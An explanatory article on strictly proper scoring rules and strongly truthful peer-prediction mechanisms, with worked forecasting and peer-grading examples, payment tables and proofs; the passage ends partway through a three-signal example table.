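# Strict properness and strong truthfulness: when payments make honest reporting the best choice

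## What it means to pay for a report

Strict properness and strong truthfulness are properties of rules for paying people or other agents for information the payer cannot see. Under a strictly proper rule, an agent earns more on average by reporting honestly than by reporting anything else, provided the payer checks the report against the real outcome or the reports of honest peers. Under a strongly truthful rule, agents also earn more when they all report honestly than under any other combination of strategies, except those in which they all relabel the answers in the same way.

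Such rules are useful wherever a payer wants careful answers from people who would otherwise gain nothing by giving them. Weather forecasting was an early case, and later ones include product reviews and peer grading in online courses. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) notes another: the human preferences that AI companies collect to train language models.

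### A forecaster and two graders

In the evening, a weather bureau asks a forecaster for the probability of rain the next morning. By noon the bureau knows whether it rained, and it pays the forecaster based on the stated probability and the weather. The bureau must choose its payment rule carefully. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that under a poor rule, forecasters find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to analyse the weather, so they start "hedging" or "playing the system" and state something other than what they think. Under any rule, though, the bureau can check the forecast against the weather.

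Suppose that two students in an online course grade the same essay on a scale from one to five, and that no teacher ever marks it. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) use a similar example in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. A grader who thinks the essay deserves a one has reason to expect a one or a two from the other grader. The course has no right answer to check the grades against, so it can only compare them with each other and rely on people who read the same essay tending to form related opinions. Each grader's payment therefore depends on what the other writes. This means that the graders are playing a game with one another, as Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, whereas the forecaster is not.

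A payer can lack a right answer for several reasons. Sometimes none exists, as with personal preferences or the "quality" of a product. Sometimes only the person reporting knows it, as when researchers running a drug trial have to ask participants whether they drank alcohol. The answer may also arrive too late to motivate anyone, as with forecasts for the distant future. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) adds the case in which the report itself decides the outcome. An admissions committee member with a veto can always make her rating come true by submitting a negative one. Lehmann describes a firm that asks for the probability of its own bankruptcy next quarter. The firm cannot pay anyone if it goes bankrupt, so whoever expects payment at the end of the quarter has an incentive to answer zero.

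Lehmann advises payers to check the truth when they can, even if the check may not happen. Someone who wants honest opinions on whether ten studies will replicate can promise to score the forecasts for whichever studies a laboratory later repeats. The chance of a check scales the expected reward but does not change which answer earns the most.

### The basic terms

*Agents* are the people or programs that answer. An agent's *signal* is what it privately observes or believes before answering, such as the forecaster's 70 percent confidence in rain or a grader's impression that an essay is weak. Its *report* is what it tells the payer. The report can differ from the signal, as when a grader who found the essay weak writes "good".

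The *mechanism* is the published rule that turns reports, and the outcome if there is one, into payments. "Each grader gets a dollar if the two grades match" is a complete mechanism, though a bad one. A *scoring rule* is a mechanism that pays a single forecaster according to the stated probabilities and the outcome. *Dual Scoring*, a note on how people choose under such rules, likens a scoring rule to a menu. Each probability the forecaster might state corresponds to a pair of payments, one for rain and one for no rain, and the forecaster chooses a pair by stating its probability. *Peer prediction* pays agents by comparing their reports with other agents' reports, with no known right answer.

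A *strategy* is a plan for what to report after each signal the agent might receive, and it may involve tossing a coin. "Write what I thought of the essay" is the honest strategy. "Always write 'good'" is an *uninformed strategy*, meaning that the report does not depend on the signal, so a grader can follow it without opening the essay. A grader who writes "weak" for every essay they thought was good and "good" for every essay they thought was weak is using a *relabelling*, a strategy whose reports contain the same information as honest ones but with the labels swapped.

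The *expected payment* is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. Miller and colleagues give an example about product ratings, and the same numbers can be used for essays. Half of the essays are strong and half are weak. A strong essay gives a grader a good impression with probability 0.85, and a weak essay does so with probability 0.45. Suppose that one grader gets a bad impression. The essay is then probably weak, but it may still be strong, and even weak essays give a good impression nearly half the time. Overall, the chance that the other grader got a good impression is about 0.54. If the other grader is honest and the course pays a dollar for matching grades, the first grader's expected payment is 54 cents for writing "good" and 46 cents for writing "weak".

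A *best reply* is a strategy with the highest expected payment, given what the others do. If her partner is honest, the grader with the bad impression does best to write "good". So does a grader with a good impression, since the partner then agrees with probability 0.71. The best reply to honesty under this mechanism is therefore to write "good" every time. Miller and colleagues make the same point about online trading. A buyer who has a bad experience with a well-reviewed eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to keep the bad experience to herself.

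An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. When matching grades earn a dollar, honest grading by both graders is not an equilibrium, because either one would gain by switching to always writing "good". Always writing "good" is an equilibrium if both do it, because neither can gain by switching. The two graders then collect a dollar for every essay without reading any, whereas two honest graders would agree, and be paid, on only 62.5 percent of essays. Miller and colleagues call the concept a Nash equilibrium, and others call it a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues prefer "correlated equilibrium" because the agents receive related signals but have no private information about their payoffs.

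A single forecaster's payments need only one property, but peer prediction needs two because one mechanism can have many equilibria. Strict properness makes honesty an equilibrium, but another equilibrium could pay more unless the mechanism is also strongly truthful.

### The standard model of the agent

Theorems about these mechanisms concern an idealised agent. Authors differ in how fully they describe this agent, but the standard model makes five assumptions.

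1. **The agent maximises expected utility.** Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result, and the agent chooses the report for which this number is highest on average. A grader who never works out which report pays best, or who settles for a payment that seems good enough, does not fit the model.

2. **Its utility is linear in the payment.** Every extra dollar is worth as much as the one before. Such an agent is *risk neutral*: it is indifferent between five dollars for certain and a coin toss for ten dollars or nothing.

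3. **It cares about the report only through the payment.** Shnayder and colleagues exclude, for example, a diner who misreports the quality of a restaurant in order to send it more customers. The assumption equally excludes a grader who dislikes lying, or who wants to spare a classmate a bad grade.

4. **It knows how signals are correlated.** The grader with the bad impression knows that the other grader got a good one with probability 0.54. Shnayder and colleagues assume that the distribution of signals is common knowledge, meaning that all agents know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Miller and colleagues make the same assumption, but they add that a rater need not do the calculation herself if she trusts the payer to do it correctly.

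5. **It has correct expectations of what others do.** If the other grader is honest, the agent expects honesty; if the other always writes "good", the agent expects that.

The forecaster's case requires only assumptions 1 to 3, while the graders' case requires all five. No other agent affects the forecaster's payment, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict anyone else's signals or behaviour. Lehmann calls honesty a *dominant strategy* here, meaning it is best whatever anyone else does, but notes that this holds only for risk-neutral agents who maximise their utility.

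The five assumptions together do not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Two graders who always write "good", and who each expect the other to do so, satisfy assumption 5 just as well as two honest graders who expect honesty. A strongly truthful mechanism pays agents the most when they are all honest, but it leads them to report honestly only under the additional assumption that they will reach the equilibrium that pays the most.

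The payment does not have to be money. Shnayder and colleagues note that it may be points that agents can exchange for awards or that bring them status, or marks that count towards a course grade. They require that agents maximise expected utility and that utility is linear in the payment, whatever its form. Linearity is hard to meet in a classroom because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, student graders care more about their final letter grades than about the numerical scores behind them. A few extra points matter a great deal to a student at the border between B and A, but not at all to one in the middle of the B range. Utility is then no longer linear in the score, so the usual theorems no longer guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium.

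### Two lines of work

The theory of scoring rules began with weather forecasting. Brier's score takes the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible event, subtracts one if the event happened and zero if it did not, squares the differences and adds them up. The average over all occasions is zero for perfect forecasts and two for the worst possible ones. Brier worked through ten actual forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42. Members of the US Weather Bureau had already used the score for several months on experimental six-hour forecasts. Some of them criticised it at first, and Brier thought this was partly because they were disillusioned to find how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

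The statistician Leonard Savage developed the general mathematics in a paper that appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, quotes at length from its closing section on practical matters. Savage named Brier's article there as the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules. He also recognized a problem with assumption 2, which is that large stakes make experts think harder but also lead them to report numbers that partly reflect the nonlinearity of their utility. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough. He raised another problem that small payments would not solve. If a company asks a geologist whether a site holds oil and drills only if the answer is encouraging, nobody finds out whether a discouraging answer was right, so the company cannot score it.

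Some payment methods are designed for cases in which the true answer is never known. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer, and computes the payment from both. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, *Management Science*, 2005) introduced the peer-prediction method, which is built directly on scoring rules. The payer uses one rater's report to calculate the probability of each possible report from a second rater, then scores those probabilities against the second rater's actual report. That report takes the place of the weather in scoring a forecast. An honest report leads to the most accurate prediction, so a rater with an unusual opinion no longer has to match the majority. However, the payer must know in advance how the raters' signals are related.

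Dasgupta and Ghosh wrote *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) with peer grading in large online courses in mind, where a grader can avoid the work by calling every essay good. Their mechanism gives each agent several tasks and rewards agreement with a peer on the same task, minus the agreement expected by chance given how often each of them gives each answer on other tasks. Two graders who always write "good" always agree, but the deduction cancels their reward. For questions with two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays the agents more. Shnayder and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two answers.

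The two lines have since grown closer. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) note that early peer-prediction mechanisms used proper scoring rules, but that these rules have played a smaller role in mechanisms that use several tasks. They show that every proper scoring rule yields a measure of how much one agent's report reveals about another's, and that this measure never rises when an agent distorts its reports. Paying agents by such a measure therefore gives them no reason to distort. The payer has to estimate the measure from the agents' reports. Aznag and colleagues prove that no fixed number of tasks allows an estimate that is correct on average for measures that come from scoring rules. For a measure based on the quadratic rule, a relative of Brier's score, however, they construct such an estimate by letting the number of tasks vary at random.

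## How strict properness makes honesty the best reply

Suppose that the weather bureau pays its forecaster, in dollars,

1 − (q − x)²

where q is the probability of rain that the forecaster states, and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. This is the *quadratic rule*. It equals one minus half of Brier's score, so that a better forecast earns more. A forecaster who states 70 percent receives 91 cents if it rains and 51 cents if it does not.

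Write p for the probability that the forecaster actually believes. The expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives 1 − p + 2pq − q², and adding and subtracting p² gives the right-hand side. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the belief, and the report appears only in (q − p)², which is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. A misreport therefore lowers the expected payment by exactly (q − p)². A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects 79 cents from reporting 70 percent, 75 cents from reporting either 50 or 90 percent, and 70 cents from reporting that rain is certain.

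The quadratic rule is therefore strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule merely *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, though others may tie with it. Strict properness rules out ties, but the difference can still be small. Under the quadratic rule, reporting a probability ten percentage points away from what the forecaster believes lowers the expected payment by one cent.

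A strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if the payer multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each, so the bureau can raise the stakes. But meteorologists often convert scores into "skill scores", which measure how far a forecaster improves on a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

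The derivation uses three of the five assumptions about the agent, each at a different point. Weighting the two payments by p and 1 − p and adding them gives the report's value to the forecaster only if the forecaster's utility is linear in money (assumption 2). In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) give the example of an analyst who believes 75 percent and faces a quadratic rule with a maximum of 100. Reporting honestly pays 81.25 on average but may pay only 43.75, while reporting 50 percent pays 75 for certain, which a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers.

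To conclude that the forecaster states p because p has the highest expected payment, we must assume that the forecaster maximises expected payment (assumption 1). We must also assume that the forecaster gains nothing from the report beyond the payments in the sum (assumption 3). If an umbrella seller also paid the forecaster one cent for every ten percentage points added to the forecast, the best report would be five points above the forecaster's belief.

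### Linear and logarithmic rules

A simpler rule would pay q dollars if it rains and 1 − q if it does not. This *linear rule* also pays more when the forecaster gave a higher probability to what happened, but it is not proper. Its expected payment is 1 − p + (2p − 1)q, which rises with q whenever p is above one half. The forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent expects 58 cents from reporting that belief and 70 cents from reporting 100 percent.

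Roth (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Forecasting with Proper Scoring Rules*, compares the linear rule with paying a gambler a dollar for correctly naming the winner of an election. The gambler names the same candidate whether he gives that candidate a 51 or a 99 percent chance of winning. Under the linear rule he reports a probability, but it is always zero or one, so the payer still learns only which candidate he thinks is more likely to win.

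Gneiting and Raftery give a version of the dollar-for-the-winner scheme as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. The agent states a full forecast and earns the dollar if the outcome it rated most likely occurs. An agent who believes an outcome has a 70 percent chance expects to earn 70 cents by reporting that honestly, and the same amount by reporting 60 or 95 percent.

The *logarithmic rule* pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it stays dry. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p and negative when q is above p, so the honest report is again the unique best one. The rule goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Its scores are never positive, so a payer who wants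 to give money rather than take it has to add a constant.

For a forecaster who believes 70 percent, the two rules attach these average costs to misreporting:

| Stated probability | Cost under the quadratic rule | Cost under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.09 | unlimited |

The unlimited penalty is the main practical drawback of the logarithmic rule. Miller and colleagues advise against the rule when the payer cannot collect large penalties. They also advise against it when some events are very unlikely, because small changes in the stated probability of such an event can change the score a great deal. Under the quadratic rule, moving a report closer to the true belief always raises the expected score, but this isn't true of the logarithmic rule under any measure of distance.

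When there are more than two outcomes, the quadratic rule can give a better score to a forecaster who assigned a lower probability to what happened. Suppose that it rains, after one forecaster gave 50 percent to rain, 50 to snow and nothing to dry weather, and another gave 48 percent to rain and 26 to each of the others. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.41 against 0.50, because the first put so much on a single wrong outcome. The logarithmic rule ignores how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the events that did not happen.

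### Savage's characterisation

Both rules follow from one construction, which Savage described in his 1971 paper. It can be drawn as a graph with the forecaster's belief p, from zero to one, on the horizontal axis and the expected payment on the vertical axis. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line from the amount the report earns in dry weather, at p = 0, to the amount it earns if it rains, at p = 1. Under the quadratic rule, the line for a report of 50 percent is flat at 75 cents, and the line for 70 percent rises from 51 cents to 91.

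A forecaster who believes p compares the heights of these lines at p and chooses the highest. If the rule is proper, that is the line for the honest report. The upper edge of the lines is therefore a curve, G(p), which gives an honest forecaster's expected payment at each belief. Each line touches this curve at its own report and never rises above it, so it is a tangent. A curve formed this way is always *convex*, meaning that it never bends downwards. For the quadratic rule, G(p) is 1 − p(1 − p), which falls from one dollar at both ends to 75 cents in the middle. At belief p, the tangent for report q lies (q − p)² below the curve, which is the amount the forecaster expects to lose by reporting q instead of p.

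The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex curve G, draw the tangent at the reported probability q, and pay the forecaster the height of the tangent at one of its ends:

- if it rains, G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)
- if it stays dry, G(q) − qG′(q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. The tangent to a convex curve never lies above it, so no misreport can earn more than an honest report. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and every misreport earns less. A rule for a yes-or-no question is therefore proper exactly when its payments come from the tangents of a convex curve, and strictly proper exactly when the curve has no straight stretches.

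For the logarithmic rule, the curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Paying a dollar when the outcome reported as likelier happens gives a V-shaped curve made of two straight pieces, so many reports tie. The lines of the linear rule all cross at a belief of one half and a payment of 50 cents. To the right of that point, the highest line is the steepest one, which is the line for a report of certainty.

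Savage called his own version of the result "figurative". McCarthy had characterised proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Hendrickson and Buehler extended this to continuous quantities in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous and more general proof, which also covers curves with corners, where several lines can touch the curve from below at the same point.

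Gneiting and Raftery also discuss a representation by Mark Schervish (1989) that gives another explanation of why exaggeration lowers a forecaster's expected score. Suppose many people must decide whether to take precautions against rain. Each has a threshold, set by what precautions cost relative to the damage they prevent, and takes them if the forecast is above it. Almost any proper rule in effect penalizes the forecaster for the resulting mistakes, with some weight on each threshold. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule puts very large weights on those near zero and one. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 percent but states 90, everyone with a threshold between the two takes precautions that the forecaster believes are not worthwhile. Adding up the expected losses from these decisions with the quadratic rule's weights gives 0.04,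 the figure in the table.

### Scoring against a peer

Miller and colleagues apply the same scoring rules to the two graders, with the second grader's report as the outcome. With the numbers introduced earlier, the course enters a forecast on the first grader's behalf: a 71 percent chance that the other writes "good" if she herself writes "good", and a 54 percent chance if she writes "bad". Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, describe this as having one agent bet on the other's report. Under the logarithmic rule, the first grader's scores are:

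| First grader writes | Other grader writes "good" | Other grader writes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "bad" | −0.62 | −0.78 |

Suppose her impression is bad and the other grader is honest. Writing "bad" has an expected score of −0.69 and writing "good" −0.75, so honesty is better. If her impression is good, the expected score is −0.60 for honesty and −0.67 for lying. A dollar for matching grades led her to hide the bad impression. With this scoring rule she has no reason to, because the forecast of 54 percent already reflects how likely the other grader is to disagree. Writing "good" would only replace it with a forecast she considers too high.

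The argument about the forecaster also applies to the grader, except that her belief is about her peer rather than about rain. It works only if different signals lead to different predictions, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. If a bad impression and a good one both implied a 60 percent chance that the other grader's impression was good, both reports would produce the same forecast and the same payment, so the grader would lose nothing by lying.

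Miller and colleagues prove that when different kinds of product generate different patterns of signals, two signals imply the same prediction only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the probabilities makes the predictions differ. Shnayder and colleagues note that if two signals do imply the same prediction, the payer can treat them as one.

Near-ties, where honesty pays only slightly more than lying, are a more practical concern. If the course used the quadratic rule, lying would reduce a grader's expected payment by the square of the distance between the two predictions, (0.71 − 0.54)², or about three cents on a one-dollar scale. The reward for reading the essay is also small. A grader who skips it does best to write "good", since 65 percent of impressions are good, and her expected logarithmic score is about −0.66. Reading the essay and reporting honestly raises this to about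 −0.63.

Miller and colleagues show that the payer can cover any fixed cost of effort by multiplying the scores by a large enough number. In this example, if reading the essay costs a grader a dollar's worth of time, the multiplier has to be about 42. Her payment would then vary by about 38 dollars depending on the two reports. Adding a constant to every payment can keep her from ever owing money, but it does not reduce the variation.

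The guarantee is weaker than the forecaster's because a peer's report, unlike the weather, can depend on a strategy. In their proof, Miller and colleagues assume that the other grader reports honestly, so the probabilities of that grader's signals are also the probabilities of that grader's reports. Assumption 5 is needed here because the first grader must expect this honesty. If she instead expects the other to always write "good", she earns −0.34 by writing "good" and −0.62 by writing "bad", whatever her own impression. Assumption 4 is needed one step earlier, when the course calculates a prediction on her behalf, because that prediction has to be the one she would make herself. Honesty is thus a best reply to honesty, and honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, but honesty is not the best reply to every strategy the others might use.

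This dependence also causes trouble when graders report one after another and each is scored against the next. The last grader has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The one before her then has no reliable report to predict, and each earlier grader loses the incentive to be honest in turn. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the last few graders in a loop. With ten graders, for instance, the payer can score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, as long as it keeps all three reports secret until the last has arrived.

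The payer must know the probabilities in advance. Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that no mechanism can make honesty strictly best for every possible group of participants unless it uses knowledge of how their information is related. A payer without that knowledge can guarantee honesty only for groups whose information has some particular structure.

### A worked example of paying for agreement

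The simplest way to pay without such knowledge is to reward matching reports, which is called *output agreement*. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture and separately type words until both have typed the same one. Waggoner and Chen report that the game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images.

Output agreement failed for the two graders, but it is strictly proper for some other questions. Consider two agents who each see one of two signals, "1" or "2", with these probabilities, which come from an example by Shnayder and colleagues:

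| | Peer sees 1 | Peer sees 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Agent sees 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Each agent earns 1 if the reports match and nothing otherwise. Suppose first that the peer is honest. If an agent sees 1, the peer also saw 1 with probability 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. If the agent sees 2, the peer also saw 2 with probability 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. Both probabilities exceed one half, so the honest report is more likely to match in either case.

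The essay example violated this condition. The payer can run the scheme without knowing the exact probabilities, but honesty is a best reply only if the condition holds.

The same result holds when the agent compares whole strategies before seeing a signal. An honest agent matches an honest peer whenever their signals agree, which happens with probability 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. An agent who always says "1" matches whenever the peer sees 1, with probability 0.55, and one who always says "2" matches with probability 0.45. An agent who swaps the labels matches only when the signals differ, with probability 0.30. Choosing among these strategies at random earns an average of their payments, so honesty earns strictly more than any other strategy when the peer is honest.

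The first column of the next table repeats these four numbers, and the other columns give the agent's expected payment when the peer uses a different strategy:

| Agent's strategy | Peer is honest | Peer always says "1" | Peer always says "2" | Peer swaps labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Always "1" | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Always "2" | 0.45 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
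| Swap labels | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

In every column the agent does best by copying the peer's strategy, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to be honest, but also for both to always say "1", for both to always say "2", or for both to swap. Strict properness concerns only the first column. It guarantees that an agent who abandons honesty alone loses at least 0.15, but it does not cover the case where both agents abandon it together.

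Miller and colleagues' more elaborate method has the same weakness. Two graders who always write "good" each score −0.34 under the logarithmic rule, while two honest ones average −0.63. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with two agents, two signals and a single question, any mechanism that asks only for signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformed equilibrium that pays more. In the two-signal example, honest agents earn 0.70 each, while agents who both always say "1" earn 1.00 each without looking at the question. A rule that avoids this problem must therefore drop at least one of the proof's conditions.

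## How strong truthfulness makes honesty the best-paid outcome

Write E(F, G) for the expected payment when one agent uses strategy F and her peer uses strategy G, and write H for honesty. Shnayder and colleagues define three properties in these terms, for mechanisms that pay both agents the same amount:

- *Strictly proper*: E(H, H) > E(F, H) for every strategy F other than honesty.
- *Strongly truthful*: E(H, H) ≥ E(F, G) for all strategies F and G, with equality only if F and G are the same relabelling.
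- *Informed truthful*: E(H, H) ≥ E(F, G) for all strategies F and G, with equality only if neither F nor G is uninformed.

Honesty counts as a relabelling that leaves every name unchanged. If the peer is honest, G equals H, and F is the same relabelling as G only if F is also H. Every other F earns strictly less, so every strongly truthful mechanism is also strictly proper.

Strict properness does not imply strong truthfulness. In the earlier two-signal example, output agreement is strictly proper, but two agents who both always report "1" earn more than two honest ones.

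Informed truthfulness is weaker than strong truthfulness because it lets other informed strategies pay as much as honesty. It makes honesty a best reply to honesty, but perhaps not the only one, so a mechanism can be informed truthful without being strictly proper. Output agreement is strictly proper but not informed truthful. Shnayder and colleagues introduced the weaker property because it still rules out the two dangers they see in practice, that agents skip the work and that they gain by misreporting what they found.

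Papers differ in how they compare honest reporting with other outcomes. Kong and colleagues compare it only with other equilibria, and call it *focal* if it pays each agent strictly more than any of them does. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) also compares it only with other equilibria, but adds up all agents' payments, so one agent may earn more in another equilibrium as long as the group earns less. These distinctions matter little when a mechanism pays both agents the same amount. The best-paid combination of strategies is then always an equilibrium, because an agent who could raise her own payment would raise both payments above the maximum, which is impossible. Waggoner and Chen use "strongly truthful" differently, for an equilibrium in which every best reply to the other agents is truthful, which is close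 to strict properness.

### What no mechanism can rule out

Jurca and Faltings showed that with two agents, two signals and one question, some uninformed equilibrium pays more than honesty. The explanation is short when the signals are positively correlated and both agents face the same payments. Any such mechanism is a table of four payments, one for each pair of reports. An agent who sees 1 is more confident that the peer saw 1 than an agent who sees 2 is. If honesty is strictly best after either signal, then saying "1" must pay more than saying "2" when the peer says "1", and less when the peer says "2". Whatever the peer says, matching it therefore pays more than not matching it, so both agents always saying "1" is an equilibrium, and so is both always saying "2". Honest agents sometimes fail to match, so on average they earn less than the better-paid kind of match, which one of these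 two uninformed equilibria pays every time.

Changing the conditions can make uninformed equilibria pay less than honesty, but it cannot remove them. Waggoner and Chen prove that one exists whenever agents choose from a finite list of reports. If the agents had no signals and simply picked reports, they would be playing a finite game, which John Nash proved always has an equilibrium, though the agents may have to randomise. If they then receive signals but all ignore them and play as before, they are still in equilibrium. An agent's signal doesn't help her predict the others' reports, because they are ignoring theirs, so she gains nothing by using it.

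Schoenebeck and Yu cite a proof by Kong and Schoenebeck that a mechanism cannot pay honesty more than a shared relabelling unless it uses knowledge of how signals are distributed. Suppose that graders in one class have a good impression of 65 percent of essays, and they all report the opposite of what they think. Their reports look like those of an honest class with good impressions of 35 percent. If a mechanism paid honesty more than swapping in the first class, it would pay swapping more than honesty in the second. A payer who knows which class it has can pay honesty more, and Kong and colleagues do so for two signals that are not equally common. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that a tie between honesty and relabelling matters in practice, because agents would have to coordinate on a relabelling that earns them nothing extra.

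### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh get around the result of Jurca and Faltings by asking about several tasks. For a pair of graders, their rule works as follows, in the form that Shnayder and colleagues give it:

1. Each grader grades at least two essays. There are at least three essays altogether, and both graders grade at least one of them.
2. The payer picks a *bonus* essay that both graded. It also picks two different *penalty* essays, one that the first grader graded and one that the second graded. The graders do not know which essays will play which role.
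3. Both earn a dollar if their grades for the bonus essay match.
4. Both lose a dollar if the first grader's grade for her penalty essay matches the second grader's grade for his.

In the two-signal example, honest agents match on the bonus task with probability 0.70. Their signals on different tasks are independent, so they match on the penalty tasks with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Honesty therefore earns 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. The other combinations of strategies earn:

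| Agent's strategy | Peer is honest | Peer always says "1" | Peer always says "2" | Peer swaps labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.195 | 0 | 0 | −0.195 |
| Always "1" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "2" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap labels | −0.195 | 0 | 0 | 0.195 |

Both agents giving the same constant report is still an equilibrium, but it now pays nothing. The only other strategy that pays as much as honesty is for both agents to swap the signal labels in the same way when they report.

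The rule also gives the grader with the bad impression a reason to report it. When both graders grade the same three essays, each essay is equally likely to be the bonus essay or her penalty essay. Writing "good" matches the other grader's report on the same essay with probability 0.54 and his report on a different essay with probability 0.65, for a net effect of −0.11. Writing "bad" matches his report on the same essay with probability 0.46 and on a different essay with probability 0.35, for a net effect of +0.11. She gains by reporting the grade that her impression makes more likely than usual, even if it is still the less likely grade. The payer doesn't need to know any of these probabilities.

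The tasks must be alike in advance, and agents must see them in random order. If both graders saw the essays in the same order, they could write "good" for odd-numbered essays and "bad" for even-numbered ones. They would then always match on the bonus essay, but much less often on the penalty essays. Shnayder and colleagues prove that with a random order, an agent who varies their strategy from task to task earns exactly as much as if they used the average of those strategies on every task.

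Dasgupta and Ghosh also treat effort as a choice. In their model, each object is of either high or low quality. A worker who makes no effort is right half the time, and one who makes an effort is right at least that often. They show that no equilibrium pays more than full effort and honesty, even when workers differ in ability. If each task also has some chance, however small, of including a trusted worker who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, full effort and honesty by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium. This holds even if the payer does not know who the trusted workers are.

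### Why the rule works

The proof by Shnayder and colleagues uses a table that they call Δ. The entry for signals i and j is

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

where P(i, j) is the probability that one agent sees i and the other sees j on the same task, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each signal on its own. A positive entry means that the two signals occur together more often than chance would produce. In the two-signal example, both entries on the diagonal are 0.40 − 0.55² = 0.30 − 0.45² = 0.0975, and both others are −0.0975. Every row and column of Δ adds up to zero, because summing P(i, j) and P(i)P(j) over j gives P(i) in both cases.

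Suppose first that neither agent randomises. The signals i and j occur together on the bonus task with probability P(i, j), and on the two penalty tasks with probability P(i)P(j). If the strategies turn i and j into the same report, the agents gain a dollar when the pair occurs on the bonus task and lose a dollar when it occurs on the penalty tasks, so the pair contributes Δ(i, j) to their expected payment. If the strategies turn i and j into different reports, the pair contributes nothing. The expected payment is therefore the sum of Δ(i, j) over all pairs on which the reports match.

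The agents' strategies thus determine which cells of Δ count toward their expected payment. When the agents are honest, these are the diagonal cells. Suppose the diagonal cells are positive and all other cells are negative, which means that seeing one signal makes every other signal less likely for the peer. Shnayder and colleagues call such signals *categorical*. The payment for honesty then includes every positive cell and no negative one, so no other strategies can earn more.

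To tie with honesty, the agents must also collect the whole diagonal and nothing else. They collect the whole diagonal only if they give the same report whenever they see the same signal, so they must use the same strategy. They avoid the other cells only if this strategy never gives the same report for two different signals, so it must be a relabelling of the signals that both agents share.

Randomising does not help, because the expected payment from a random strategy is an average of the expected payments from deterministic strategies. The rule is therefore strongly truthful whenever signals are categorical. With two signals, positive correlation is enough to make them categorical, because each row adds up to zero and a positive diagonal entry therefore makes the other entry negative.

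### A case in which the two properties separate

With three or more signals, positive correlation between identical signals is no longer enough. Suppose that graders choose between grades 1, 2 and 3, and that 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. The table gives the joint probabilities of their impressions, with Δ in brackets:

| | Peer sees 1 | Peer sees 2 | Peer sees 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader sees 1 | 0.15 (0.06) | 0.12 (0.03) | 0.03 (−0.09) |
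| Grader sees 2 | 0.12 (0.03) | 0.14 (0.05) | 0.04 (−0.08) |
| Grader sees 3 | 0.03 (−0.09) | 0.04 (−0.08) | 0.33 (0.17) |

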